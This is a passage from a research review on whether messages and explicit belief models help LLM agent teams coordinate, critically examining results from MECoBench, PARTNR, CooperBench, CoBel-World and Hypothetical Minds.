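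Besides the lost time, another cause may be that agents in a chain tended to follow earlier speakers, which made them slower to move on to better resources. Talking did help in one way. GPT-5.4 agents tried less often to collect something without the necessary tools, but this gain was too small to offset the losses from the meetings.

A leader helped only the two weaker models, and only in teams of six. The improvement is fairly clear for Llama-4-Scout, but the GPT-5.4-mini scores overlap too much to confirm it with five runs.

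The leader and chain structures require agents to talk, so none of this tests what happens when an agent speaks only if it has something useful to tell its partner. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues also tried a more selective method, in which software checks the agents' plans against the rules of the task and predicts which ones will fail. It then starts a conversation among the agents concerned and tells them what the problem is. The software does not model what any agent believes. They report that this method raised task success, although the extra conversations required more messages and made decisions slower.

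### Two cases without bodies

Messages helped agents without bodies cooperate in a simple game, but did not significantly raise their success on coding tasks. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), one word per player brought almost full cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag, while a player who hunts a hare is sure of 3. Coding agents need to tell each other far more than whether they will cooperate. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two agents add different features to separate copies of the same program, then merged their work. Messages significantly reduced clashing edits for four of the five models tested, but did not significantly raise the success rate for any. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single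 agent that built both features.

### Why the results conflict

How much agents lose without messages depends a good deal on whether they must act together. In *MECoBench*, Gemma4-31B lost 11 points without messages when the agents could work separately and 65 when they had to hand objects over. In ALEM, removing messages likewise hurt coordination more than ordinary progress. CoELA's result also fits, since either of its agents could do any part of the work. MA-Crafter does not fit, because its best resources need several agents at once and silent GPT-5.4 teams still scored highest.

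One possible reason is that copies of the same model can sometimes agree without talking. In the Stag Hunt without messages, Madmoun and Lahlou found no cooperation among four different models, but a 52% cooperation rate in a group of two pairs, each from the same model family. Every MA-Crafter team used a single model, and three copies of GPT-5.4 looking for the next resource may well choose the same one. But the silent *MECoBench* teams also used a single model, and they still failed at handovers, which require agreement on an exact place and time.

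Messages also tend to help more when sending them takes less time. Sending one takes no time in *MECoBench* and ALEM, where messages help a great deal. It takes one step in C-WAH, where CoELA's agents gained nothing significant from messages, and real time in MA-Crafter, where messages usually hurt. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also found that success fell in PARTNR when agents could talk. These environments differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

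Whether talking uses up resources also depends on what the researchers count. On *MECoBench*'s parallel tasks, Gemma4-31B agents used about 5,400 tokens per step when they talked and about 3,600 when they were silent. With an equal token budget, the silent team could have taken about 50% more steps than the talking team. But the time spent on messages can't explain the CooperBench results, because agents there spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, yet raising the action limit did not improve their results.

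Larger teams have more reason to talk, because they have more to agree on, but they also have more talking to do. How they organize it matters a great deal. Followers can answer a leader at the same time, whereas each agent in a chain has to wait for all the earlier speakers. Six GPT-5.4 agents got through 21 game steps in a chain and 46 under a leader. On a small set of 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues saw success fall from 69% with two talking agents to 30% with four.

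Model strength has no consistent effect on how much messages help. Qwen3-VL-8B was too weak to make much use of messages in sequential tasks, while Gemini lost more coordination than Gemma when Tessera and colleagues removed their messages. In MA-Crafter, GPT-5.4 lost the most points by talking because it had the most to gain from each step. A model that is good at a task is also not necessarily good at coordinating. In ALEM's hardest setting, GPT-5.4 came second among 13 models for ordinary progress, but its coordination score was less than half that of the much smaller Gemma-4-26B. InternVL3.5-241B completed 83% of *MECoBench*'s parallel tasks alone and 72% with a partner, but only 3% of the sequential tasks.

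The content of the messages matters most for the question of belief models. Nearly all the clear benefits come from settling who does what and when. In *MECoBench*, teams succeeded 12 to 13 points more often when an agent asked its partner for a specific action, such as grabbing or checking something. When an agent reported objects it had found, success was 5 points higher on parallel tasks but 7 points lower on sequential ones. These figures pool all the models, so they may partly reflect which models tend to write which messages. But the test without messages also supports the view that the benefit comes from coordinating actions, because the agents already knew where the objects might be.

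*MECoBench* also has a setting that hides those locations, and talking teams did much worse in it. Hiding the locations had no consistent effect on the benefit of adding a talking partner, which fell from 22 points to 4 for Qwen3-VL-32B but rose from 1 point to 16 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Neither comparison includes a silent pair, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from messages.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that agents need some way to share their intentions, whether in sentences, on a board or in coded reports. They are much weaker evidence that messages can replace a record of what a partner believes about the world, because none of them tests whether giving silent agents such a record would make up for the missing messages.

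CooperBench suggests that even a clear message may not be enough for agents to cooperate. Its agents could agree on which lines of code each would edit and still fail because they had never discussed what values the code should use. Others failed despite receiving the necessary information. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand and attributed 42% to an agent disregarding work that its partner had clearly announced. In one, an agent told its partner exactly where it would insert some code, and the partner wrote its own part as though that code would not exist. The message was already in the partner's prompt, so the partner might also have ignored a separate record of the first agent's changes.

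## Whether messages tell the partner what it does not know

Comparing talking teams with silent ones shows whether messages helped, but not whether they told the partner anything new. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür studied both questions in PARTNR by letting a robot and a humanoid message each other and comparing the objects they named with what each had seen. Messages almost eliminated duplicated actions, but the agents completed fewer tasks, and neither agent had seen about two thirds of the objects they named. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that this ungrounded content cancels the benefit of talking, but their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

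### Less conflict, fewer completed tasks

The two agents start in different rooms, and each keeps a private map. In the silent condition they can't send messages. In the costed condition an agent sends a message instead of acting, and in the free condition it can send one along with an action. Both talking conditions also have a version that encourages more messages. The language models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, which date from 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026.

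Besides success, the researchers measured how often the agents got in each other's way:

R_conf = (1/|T|) Σₜ 1[αₜ⁽⁰⁾ = αₜ⁽¹⁾]

T is the set of steps at which both agents replan, and α is an agent's chosen action together with its target. The bracket counts 1 when the two choices are identical and 0 otherwise, so R_conf is the rate of action conflict. These are the results for Sonnet:

| Condition | Success rate | Percent complete | Action conflict | Messages per episode |
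|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed | 52.9% | 71.6% | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free | 41.2% | 52.0% | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2% | 41.0% | 0.014 | 19.2 |

When two silent agents chose at the same moment, they nearly always chose the same thing, as one would expect from two copies of one model with the same instruction. These conflicts mostly waste steps, so removing them does not necessarily raise the success rate.

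Costed messages lowered the success rate by 18 points but the percentage of work completed by only 4. The table implies that in the episodes they failed, silent teams had done about 17% of the work and talking teams about 40%. Many talking teams therefore seem to have stopped partway. This fits a pattern in the logs, in which one agent announces that a phase is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop replanning. Silent agents given the same tasks kept going and finished.

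The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give the sample as 80 episodes in one place and 100 in another, but these success rates are impossible with either. The rates match 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes out of 51, and no other sample size up to 100 fits all five. If the sample was 51, silent and costed teams differ by nine tasks, and silent and free teams differ by fifteen, which is harder to attribute to chance.

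Success also fell for the other models, by 36.8 percentage points for Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. The paper reports these drops as significant at the 1% level on 80 episodes. But a 5-point drop would be a net loss of four tasks, too few to be significant at that level, and no whole number of tasks out of 80 gives 36.8%. The step limit is also unclear. The paper gives both 10,000 and 2,000, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's conference poster gives 2,000, but one of the published episodes was still running at step 2,727.

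In a larger experiment on PARTNR-Dialog, Zhou and colleagues compared silent agents with agents that could talk instead of acting, and got mixed results. Messages lowered success from 62% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73% to 70% for Llama-3.1-70B, but raised it from 59% to 60% for Gemma-3-12B and from 64% to 70% for Qwen-3-14B. So messages in PARTNR don't always do harm, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weakest model may have used them badly. After training on learned rules, talking agents did better than silent ones with every model except Llama-3.1-8B. But the silent agents had no such training, so part of that gain may come from doing the household tasks better.

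### Measuring what a message adds

To study the content of messages, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür start from V_i(t), the set of rooms, furniture and objects that agent i has seen by step t. For each message m, software searches the text for simulator names such as toy_pineapple_0 and collects them in a set μ(m). An agent's belief set is everything it has seen plus everything named in the messages it has received:

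B_i(t) = V_i(t) ∪ ⋃ μ(m)

Two measures of overlap follow. Observation convergence compares what the agents have seen, and belief convergence compares their belief sets:

OC = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

BC = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|

The alignment gap, BC − OC, is meant to isolate what messages contribute beyond exploring the same rooms. It is always zero for silent agents.

Suppose Alice has seen objects {a, b, c, d} and Bob has seen {b, c, d, e}. They share three of the five objects, so OC is 3/5. If Alice truthfully tells Bob about a, his belief set becomes {a, b, c, d, e}, and BC rises to 4/5. If the same message also names two invented objects, x and y, Bob's set grows to seven. The agents still share only four objects, so BC is 4/7, slightly less than the 3/5 it would have been if Alice had said nothing.

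That last result depends on the formula adding x and y to Bob's beliefs but not to Alice's, although she named them. If she believes in them too, the agents share six of seven beliefs, and BC rises to 6/7. A negative alignment gap therefore doesn't show that the agents disagree, because they may both believe in the same thing that doesn't exist.

The researchers compute these belief sets afterwards, and the agents themselves don't hold them. The computation assumes that a receiver notices and believes every name in a message. The sets contain names but not locations, so if Alice and Bob have both seen the apple and Bob then moves it, they still count as aligned, even though Alice would look in the wrong place.

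Two further measures describe the messages themselves. For a sender s and a receiver r, information novelty is the share of named things that the sender has seen and the receiver hasn't:

IN(m) = |μ(m) ∩ (V_s \ V_r)| / |μ(m)|

Here V_s \ V_r means what is in the sender's set but not in the receiver's. Alice's truthful message scores 1, and the version with x and y scores 1/3. But an agent can score well by luck if its partner has seen very little. Belief-sensitive messaging therefore subtracts the score that an agent would get by naming things it had seen at random:

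BSM = Pr(v ∈ V_s \ V_r | v ∈ μ(m)) − Pr(v ∈ V_s \ V_r | v ∈ V_s)

One of the four things Alice has seen is new to Bob, so the second term is 1/4. Her truthful message scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A message that names only b scores 0 − 1/4 = −0.25, and one that names a, x and y scores 1/3 − 1/4, or about 0.08.

A positive score means that the sender favours things its partner hasn't seen. It doesn't show that the sender models its partner, since an agent that announces each object on first sight will often score well. An agent that does model its partner can also score badly, because the measures give no credit for the kind of message for which tracking a partner's beliefs is most useful. If Bob tells Alice that he has moved the apple, for example, the message scores zero for novelty because she has seen the apple before.

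### What the agents named

The software sorted each name by who had seen the thing it referred to:

| Condition | Both agents | Sender only | Receiver only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costed | 110 (22%) | 59 (12%) | 5 (1%) | 337 (66%) | 511 |
| Free | 95 (25%) | 31 (8%) | 4 (1%) | 245 (65%) | 375 |

Only about one in ten object names in the messages directly gave the partner new information. The largest group, names of things neither agent had seen, includes both invented facts, such as a report of a kettle the agent never found, and plans, such as a proposal to look for the kettle mentioned in its instructions. An agent can hardly plan a search without naming the object it is looking for. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür acknowledge both kinds by describing these names as "hallucinated or forecasted", but they don't count them separately.

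To check their method, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-4.1-mini read 60 messages and find references in ordinary prose as well as simulator names. It found 206 references, compared with the software's 63, and 82% of the 206 were to things neither agent had seen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür therefore treat their figure of two thirds as a lower bound. But many of the extra references were phrases such as "the lamp", which agents would use for an object named in the task. The check shows that agents often talk about things they haven't found yet, but it is weak evidence of how often they make things up.

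Scores for belief-sensitive messaging were negative, at −0.085 with costed messages and −0.232 with free ones. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür interpret negative scores as a preference for common ground, but naming objects the sender has not seen also lowers the score, because those objects can never count as news. In the costed condition, 12% of names were for things only the sender had seen, so a score of −0.085 implies that such things made up about 20% of everything senders had seen. Among the 169 names for things the sender had seen, 35% were for things new to the receiver. If both sets of figures cover the same messages, agents in the costed condition therefore favoured news when they named something they had seen. With free messages, 25% of such names were for things new to the receiver, compared with about 31% of everything senders had seen, so those agents leaned slightly towards what their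 partner already knew.

Mentioning shared objects can still be useful, because it helps the agents settle who will fetch what. Plans scored −0.155 in the costed condition, lower than status reports at 0.001, as expected of messages that assign work. Plans may also be why action conflict nearly disappeared.

When sending a message did not use up an action, agents repeated almost identical status updates and sent runs of near-copies announcing that they were blocked. The score for status reports fell from 0.001 to −0.194. Agents that had to give up an action for each message did not produce these runs. An agent that kept track of what it had already told its partner would have less reason to repeat itself, but a rule against sending the same message twice would probably stop most of the repetition too.

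### One useful report and one imaginary kettle

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür present Episode 771, from the costed condition, as a case where messages worked as the theory predicts. The agents had to put a toy pineapple beside some toy food, then move both to the kitchen shelves. The humanoid agreed to wait for a report before starting the second phase. At step 2,724, the robot reported that the pineapple was on a particular kitchen counter and included the exact command for placing the food next to it. Three steps later, it reported that the two were together and the humanoid could go on. The humanoid had not seen everything the robot named, and the agents also used the messages to settle when each phase should begin.

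Even here, the robot's first report named the kitchen, the counter, the pineapple and the food, and the software classed two of these four as things neither agent had seen. If the robot really had just put the pineapple on that counter, it must have seen at least three of the four. Some of the "neither" names in the table may therefore come from errors in the record of what each agent had seen.

In episode 315, from the free condition, the agents had to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put them all on a chair in the dining room. At step 1 the robot falsely announced that it had moved the kettle. At step 2 the humanoid, which had not found the kettle either, confirmed that this phase was complete, while the robot reported that it didn't know where the kettle was. The humanoid then told the robot that the kettle had already been moved, and the robot accepted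 this.

When neither agent could find the other objects, they agreed to skip them. The humanoid later went to fetch the kettle from the entryway and then announced that it had put the kettle on a dining-room chair, but it wasn't there. The talking agents completed none of the task, while silent agents had completed 83% of it.

The humanoid's only evidence that the kettle had moved was a message from the robot, which had since written that it couldn't find the kettle. A record of who had seen what, linking each claim to its source, would have exposed the contradiction. But both messages were already in the humanoid's prompt, and it could have found out whether the kettle had moved by checking the entryway, without any model of its partner.

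In this episode, the agents mostly wrote "the kettle" and "the lamp" instead of simulator names, so the software missed most of these references. As a result, the damaging false claim had little effect on the alignment gap.

### Does ungrounded content explain the failures?

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured an alignment gap of −0.15 with costed messages and −0.05 with free ones. When they left out names of things neither agent had seen, the gaps became +0.19 and +0.06. They infer that truthful messages bring the agents' beliefs closer together, that ungrounded messages undo this, and that the agents complete fewer tasks as a result.

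The first part nearly follows from how the overlap is calculated, because a true report of something the partner hasn't seen usually raises the overlap, and a name that only one belief set contains always lowers it. The link to success is weaker, since costed teams had a more negative alignment gap than free teams but completed more tasks. If this kind of misalignment were the main reason for failure, one would expect costed teams to complete fewer.

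Silent teams also had the greatest observation overlap, at 0.92, because both agents searched most of the house. Costed teams had an overlap of 0.67, and would have reached only 0.86 even with the grounded messages added. One of the main benefits of talking is that agents can divide the search, which lowers observation convergence by design. A high overlap can therefore be a sign of duplicated work.

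The episodes show how a false report can spread from one agent to the other and end in failure, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to change the messages. They could delete claims about things the sender had never seen, deliver the rest, and measure whether success recovers. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür removed the names of things the sender had not seen, but only from the analysis, after the agents had acted on the messages. *CommCP* (2026) observes that current systems send whatever the language model writes and lack ways to assess the quality of messages.

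### Choosing what to send, and to whom

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three ways a message can fail: its format may leave out information the team needs, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the receiver may misuse the right ones. The agents in its tasks have no bodies or rooms to move through, but each task has a known correct answer, which makes it possible to tell these failures apart.

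In one task, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered, another knows which one arrived, and they must work out whether the two match. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it sees. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can answer the question by exchanging the connector types. In a version with several product features, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while sharing the underlying facts gave 60. A household agent should therefore report what it saw, such as "the bedroom table is empty", and not only its conclusion that the apple is probably elsewhere.

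Chu and Shen also tested whether asking first helps. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries, and the other needed a single entry. With messages limited to 64 tokens, a table holder that didn't know which entry its partner needed sent as many entries as would fit, and the team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the partner asked first, two Qwen models got all 100 right. A question can thus replace a belief model, because the sender no longer has to infer what its partner lacks, though a partner with a false belief has no reason to ask.

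Asking first didn't always help. A smaller Gemma model left the query out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it answered no more cases correctly than when the table holder sent what it could without being asked. Even with complete information, in a compressed table of 1,024 entries, one Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly and needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25.

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, studied the choice of recipient. In their grid game, four to eight agents collect resources, and each sees only the squares around it. All the agents in this comparison keep a memory of what they have found. In one version they message a random teammate. In another, a separate step first decides whether a message is needed and who should get it. A further version gives the messages fixed fields for the agent's state, observations and plans. Scores are percentages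 of a reference score for each map:

| Model | No messages | Random teammate | Chosen teammate | Chosen teammate, fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |

For Qwen-Plus, messaging a random teammate brought no benefit, while choosing when and whom to message raised the score by more than six points. Some judgement about who needs a message clearly helps, but it may be based on where teammates are and what they are doing rather than on what they believe. Giving messages fixed fields added one or two points and cut the text the agents sent by 20% to 46%. The fields also separate observations from plans, which should help a receiver tell what the sender has seen from what it predicts.

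### When better messages don't help

Adding instructions to the prompt can prevent some failures. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents on four puzzles, and the pairs solved 60.5%. In failed conversations, agents commonly ignored feedback and repeated an approach that had already failed. The researchers then added six instructions to both agents' prompts, one for each kind of failure they had identified, and success rose to 70.5% in 200 further conversations. Because they added all six at once, the result doesn't show which ones helped, but it suggests that some failures can be fixed without a new belief model.

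The puzzle meant to test perspective-taking was the easiest, with an 80% success rate. Each agent saw a version of the same scene with two objects missing, and the pair had to find all four differences. An agent can do this by listing everything it sees, without considering its partner's view. The hardest puzzle, with a 34% success rate, required one agent to describe abstract figures so that the other could identify them. This depends as much on observing and describing the figures carefully as on understanding what the partner knows.

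In another experiment, the language models whose messages were graded higher made less progress on the task. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three directors guided a builder in copying a structure of coloured blocks. Each director saw one side of the target, and the builder saw only the unfinished structure and the current turn's messages. GPT-4o-mini played the builder and also graded whether each director's message added something new, drew on that director's own view, and dealt with conflicts between directors. As directors, seven commercial models averaged 0.64 on this scale and eight models with downloadable weights averaged 0.50. But the commercial models scored 0.39 for progress on the structure, while the downloadable models scored 0.53.

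Nath and colleagues trace this to what they call correction spirals. A director that focuses on what only it can see tends to notice errors that the others can't, and asks the builder to remove blocks. Three directors may each ask for a different removal, but the builder can make only one move per turn and the game ends after twenty turns. Across the 15 models, the tendency to request unnecessary removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress. Once the researchers controlled for this tendency, how much directors used their own view had no significant further effect.

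The comparison is rough because it covers 15 models and relies on a small model's grades. The builder also chose from up to five moves that software had already checked against the target, so it could make progress even when the directors' messages were vague. This may have helped directors who asked for few corrections. Each director had only part of the information the builder needed, and a message that was new and true could still be badly timed. The builder was more likely to make a correct move when the directors' messages together gave it enough information, but the grades for individual messages hardly differed between good and bad turns.

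## Agents that keep explicit beliefs about the world and their partner

None of the agents described so far keeps a lasting record of what its partner believes. Some researchers have given agents written beliefs and found that teams of these agents finish sooner and talk less. The written beliefs also serve as a memory, which makes the results hard to interpret. If Bob writes down where the apple is and what Alice knows about it, he may do better only because he remembers where the apple is.

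### A written belief state for a bomb squad

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, had three agents search five connected rooms for five bombs. A bomb has one to three phases, and each phase needs a wire cutter of a particular colour. Each agent carries two of the three colours, so some bombs need more than one agent. In each round, an agent moves, inspects a bomb or uses a cutter, and can also message the whole team. It knows where its teammates are but sees only its own room. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points per phase, up to 90.

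The agents' prompts contained the rules and only the last two rounds of play. In one version, each agent also kept a belief state, a short text that it updated after every observation and before choosing an action. The text listed how the rooms connected, each teammate's location and cutters, and each bomb's location and colour sequence. When an agent found that a bomb's sequence was red, it replaced "unknown" with "red", and the entry remained for later rounds.

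During the game, the researchers asked each agent what it knew ("Do you know the sequence of bomb 3?"), what a teammate knew, and whether a teammate was aware of what the agent knew. Human annotators judged the answers using the full history of the game.

| Team | Rounds | Valid actions | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | Teammate's view of own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.3 | 71.8% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
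| GPT-4 with belief state | 12.3 | 86.1% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Trained agents | 11.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Central planner | 6.0 | – | – | – | – |

All four teams defused every bomb. The trained agents had 45 million steps of reinforcement learning, and the central planner had complete information and directed everyone. Li and colleagues ran only three trials per condition, but a difference of 16 rounds is large compared with the standard deviation between trials of two to three rounds.

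The belief state clearly helped, but it held only facts about the world and the teammates' visible state, not what any teammate knew or believed. Li and colleagues call it a record of world knowledge and suggest adding teammates' knowledge in later work.

The simplest explanation for the gain is that the belief state serves as memory. Without it, an agent that inspected a bomb in round 3 no longer had the result in its prompt by round 6, unless someone had repeated it. The belief state also halved the share of invalid actions, such as walking between unconnected rooms, and these errors have little to do with teammates. Answers about the agent's own knowledge improved by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20 points for answers about a teammate's knowledge. An agent that has forgotten what is in a room will also struggle to work out which teammates know.

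Even with the record, the agents made mistakes about what had happened between them. In one case, an agent named Alpha announced that it was going to Room 8, which it could not reach from its location. When the researchers asked whether its teammate Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8, Alpha answered that Charlie might assume Alpha would eventually learn them, overlooking that it had never reached the room.

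These agents had room for only 4,096 tokens. Current models could fit the whole game in their prompts, and the experiment does not show whether a belief state would still help them.

### How CoBel-World records beliefs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, added the missing entries. Their system, CoBel-World, which they released in September 2025 and revised in January 2026, records what an agent believes about the world and what it takes its partner to believe. Its notation has three levels:

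s ::= ⟨e₁, PRED, e₂⟩ | ⟨e, PROP, v⟩

b⁰ ::= nᵢ BEL s

b¹ ::= nᵢ BEL (nⱼ BEL s)

A state s either relates two things, as in "apple IN bedroom", or gives one thing a property, as in "bedroom EXPLORED all". BEL means "believes", and nᵢ and nⱼ are agents. b⁰ is a world belief, and b¹ is a first-order partner belief. The notation has no higher-order beliefs, so Bob can't record what Alice thinks he believes.

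Before the task starts, the agents agree on a set of belief rules. Alice proposes a list, Bob criticises it, and Alice revises it. Wang and colleagues describe the rules as encoding the task's constraints and logical dependencies, but the sixteen rules they print are only sentence patterns, such as "?agentA BELIEVE ?agentB BELIEVE ?object IN ?room". These patterns determine what kinds of belief an agent can write down, but they don't include, for example, the rule that an agent entering a room learns what is in it.

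During the task, a language model converts messages into this notation. Suppose Bob writes to Alice: "I've explored all of the bedroom and found an apple there. I'm holding a cup. I plan to take the cup to the kitchen." The agents' records would then gain these entries:

| Content | Alice's world belief | Alice's belief about Bob | Bob's belief about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Alice BEL (bedroom EXPLORED all) | Alice BEL (Bob BEL (bedroom EXPLORED all)) | Bob BEL (Alice BEL (bedroom EXPLORED all)) |
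| Apple | Alice BEL (apple IN bedroom) | Alice BEL (Bob BEL (apple IN bedroom)) | Bob BEL (Alice BEL (apple IN bedroom)) |
| Cup | Alice BEL (Bob HOLD cup) | Alice BEL (Bob BEL (Bob HOLD cup)) | Bob BEL (Alice BEL (Bob HOLD cup)) |

The system stores Bob's plan separately. If Bob later carries the apple to the living room, he updates his world belief, but his record of Alice's belief still has the apple in the bedroom. The two entries now differ, which gives him a reason to send a correction.

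But this record covers only part of what Alice might know. The formula for updating world beliefs takes in everything the agent sees and hears, while the one for partner beliefs takes in only messages:

b⁰ₜ = LLM(R, oₜ)

b¹ₜ = LLM(R, o_c)

R is the set of agreed rules, oₜ is everything the agent observes at step t, and o_c is the messages alone. The prompt also forbids adding information that the dialogue doesn't contain. This update tracks only what the agents have told each other, so if Alice walks into the living room and sees the apple, Bob has no way to record that she now knows where it is, even if he is standing next to her.

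### Predicting, then deciding whether to speak

Once the beliefs are up to date, the language model reasons about where the remaining objects might be and drafts a plan for its own agent. It then does the same from the partner's point of view. For example, Bob's model receives a prompt that begins "I am Alice" and lists his partner Alice's three most likely plans, each one to three actions long.

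In response to a further prompt, the model compares the two agents' plans and beliefs, looking for conflicting plans, such as both agents setting out to search the living room, and for important facts that only one of them has. It has instructions to ignore small differences and to answer yes only if serious trouble is likely. If it answers yes, it lists the facts the partner lacks, writes a message containing those facts and its own plan, and replans around the partner's expected plan. Otherwise the agent acts without speaking.

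Wang and colleagues model this procedure on a Bayesian filter, which keeps a probability for every possible state of the world and revises it in two steps:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′, a) b̄(s′)

The first line gives the probability of each new state s′ after the agents take actions a, where T is the probability of moving from state s to s′. The second line raises the probability of states that fit the new observation o′ and lowers the rest. CoBel-World replaces both calculations with a language model's judgement, and its records contain no probabilities, so Bob can't write that the apple is probably in the bedroom or that Alice may have seen it.

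### Whether the results make belief models "essential"

Wang and colleagues tested CoBel-World on the same two environments as CoELA and CaPo, the earlier systems that serve as its baselines. These are the results on TDW-MAT, with the share of objects delivered and the number of message tokens per episode:

| Model | CoELA, delivered | CaPo, delivered | CoBel-World, delivered | CoELA, tokens | CoBel-World, tokens |
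|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 2,512 | 901 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 64.6% | 84.6% | 3,735 | 1,475 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 79.7% | 3,000 | 641 |

On C-WAH with GPT-4o, CoBel-World needed 52 steps with symbolic observations, compared with 60 for the better of the two baselines. With camera images, it needed 71 steps, compared with 99 for the better baseline.

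Wang and colleagues report that CoBel-World cuts message tokens by 64% to 79%, though their averages for the two environments range from 60% to 84%. These figures exclude the text the agents generate to update beliefs, predict plans and compare them, so CoBel-World may reduce communication without reducing computation.

The time saved on messages can't explain much of the improvement in deliveries. At roughly four characters per token and 500 characters per frame, the 1,600 tokens saved with GPT-4o would take up about 13 of the 3,000 frames allowed. Most of the improvement must come from the agents making better decisions about where to go and what to carry.

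In an ablation on C-WAH with GPT-4o, the full system took 52 steps. It took 55 when it kept its beliefs in ordinary sentences instead of symbols, a small difference on ten episodes, and 68 without belief updating and prediction. Wang and colleagues conclude from the last result that inferring a partner's intentions makes collaboration more proactive, but that ablation also removed the agents' procedure for updating beliefs about the world and planning from them. The reduced system did worse than CoELA, which took about 61 steps without modeling its partner's beliefs, so the ablation probably damaged something besides the partner model.

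The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that explicit belief modelling is "essential for efficient and human-like collaboration". CoELA, which has no such model, delivered 80.7% of the objects with GPT-4o. CoTS, which searches over shared plans and also keeps no record of partner beliefs, needed only 49 steps on symbolic C-WAH with GPT-4. The comparison with CoTS is rough because the language models differ, and CoBel-World needed fewer steps than CoTS with camera images (71 against 81). The experiments involved no people, so they provide no direct evidence about human-like collaboration. It is fairer to conclude that the records, predictions and checks are useful in combination.

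Results from mixed teams don't settle which part of CoBel-World produces its gain. On TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, a CoELA agent paired with a CoBel-World agent delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%. Replacing one CoELA agent thus gave more than half of the full gain, even though the remaining CoELA agent kept no belief record. CoBel-World may simply make each agent a better worker, but an agent with a good model of its partner could also avoid duplicated work on its own.

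The belief records can also be wrong or go unused. In one failure, Alice told Bob that she had explored part of the office and would keep exploring it and carry objects to the bed. Bob's model combined the two places and recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office. In another, Alice correctly noted that she had last seen Bob in the office, but she went to search it herself instead of using this information to avoid repeating his work.

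### Modelling a partner's strategy without messages

Some systems model what a partner is trying to do instead of what it knows. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built for Melting Pot, a collection of games in which players move around a small map. The agent watches the other players, writes hypotheses about their strategies in ordinary language, and keeps the ones that predict their behaviour. It neither sends nor receives messages.

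For each hypothesis, a language model predicts what the other player will do next. The hypothesis earns a reward r of 1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong, and its value V changes by

V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

The agent accepts a hypothesis when V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single wrong prediction then lowers V to 0.23, and the agent stops accepting the hypothesis. This lets it quickly abandon an outdated view of its partner, whereas CoBel-World's method does not check recorded beliefs against what the partner does.

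In one cooperative game, two players make tomato soup in a divided kitchen, where each side is closer to some of the things they need. The partner may be skilled or may do nothing. Hypothetical Minds scored higher than every baseline with every partner. Its lead was clearest when the partner did useful work. The other language-model agents did relatively well with an idle partner, when there was little to adapt to. This pattern makes sense if the partner model is what helps.

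Cross and colleagues' comparison of their agent with a baseline, PlanReAct, comes closer to isolating the effect of a partner model than CoBel-World's ablation does. Both agents had the same memory and the same module for choosing actions, so they differed only in the module that forms hypotheses about others. But that module also makes many more calls to the language model, and extra reasoning of any kind might help. The researchers removed individual parts of the module only in a competitive game based on Rock, Paper, Scissors, so the results don't show which parts matter for cooperation. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that tests of the partner model didn't vary what the agent could observe of the others, so they don't show how the model compares with letting the agent see more, or with instructing it to predict its partner's next action.

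A partner model of this kind doesn't always help. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tested Hypothetical Minds with new partners in Overcooked, another cooking game. On average, it scored about the same as ProAgent, a planner that doesn't revise its beliefs about its partner during play. Their own agent did better in most settings by using its partner model to decide when to abandon a plan.

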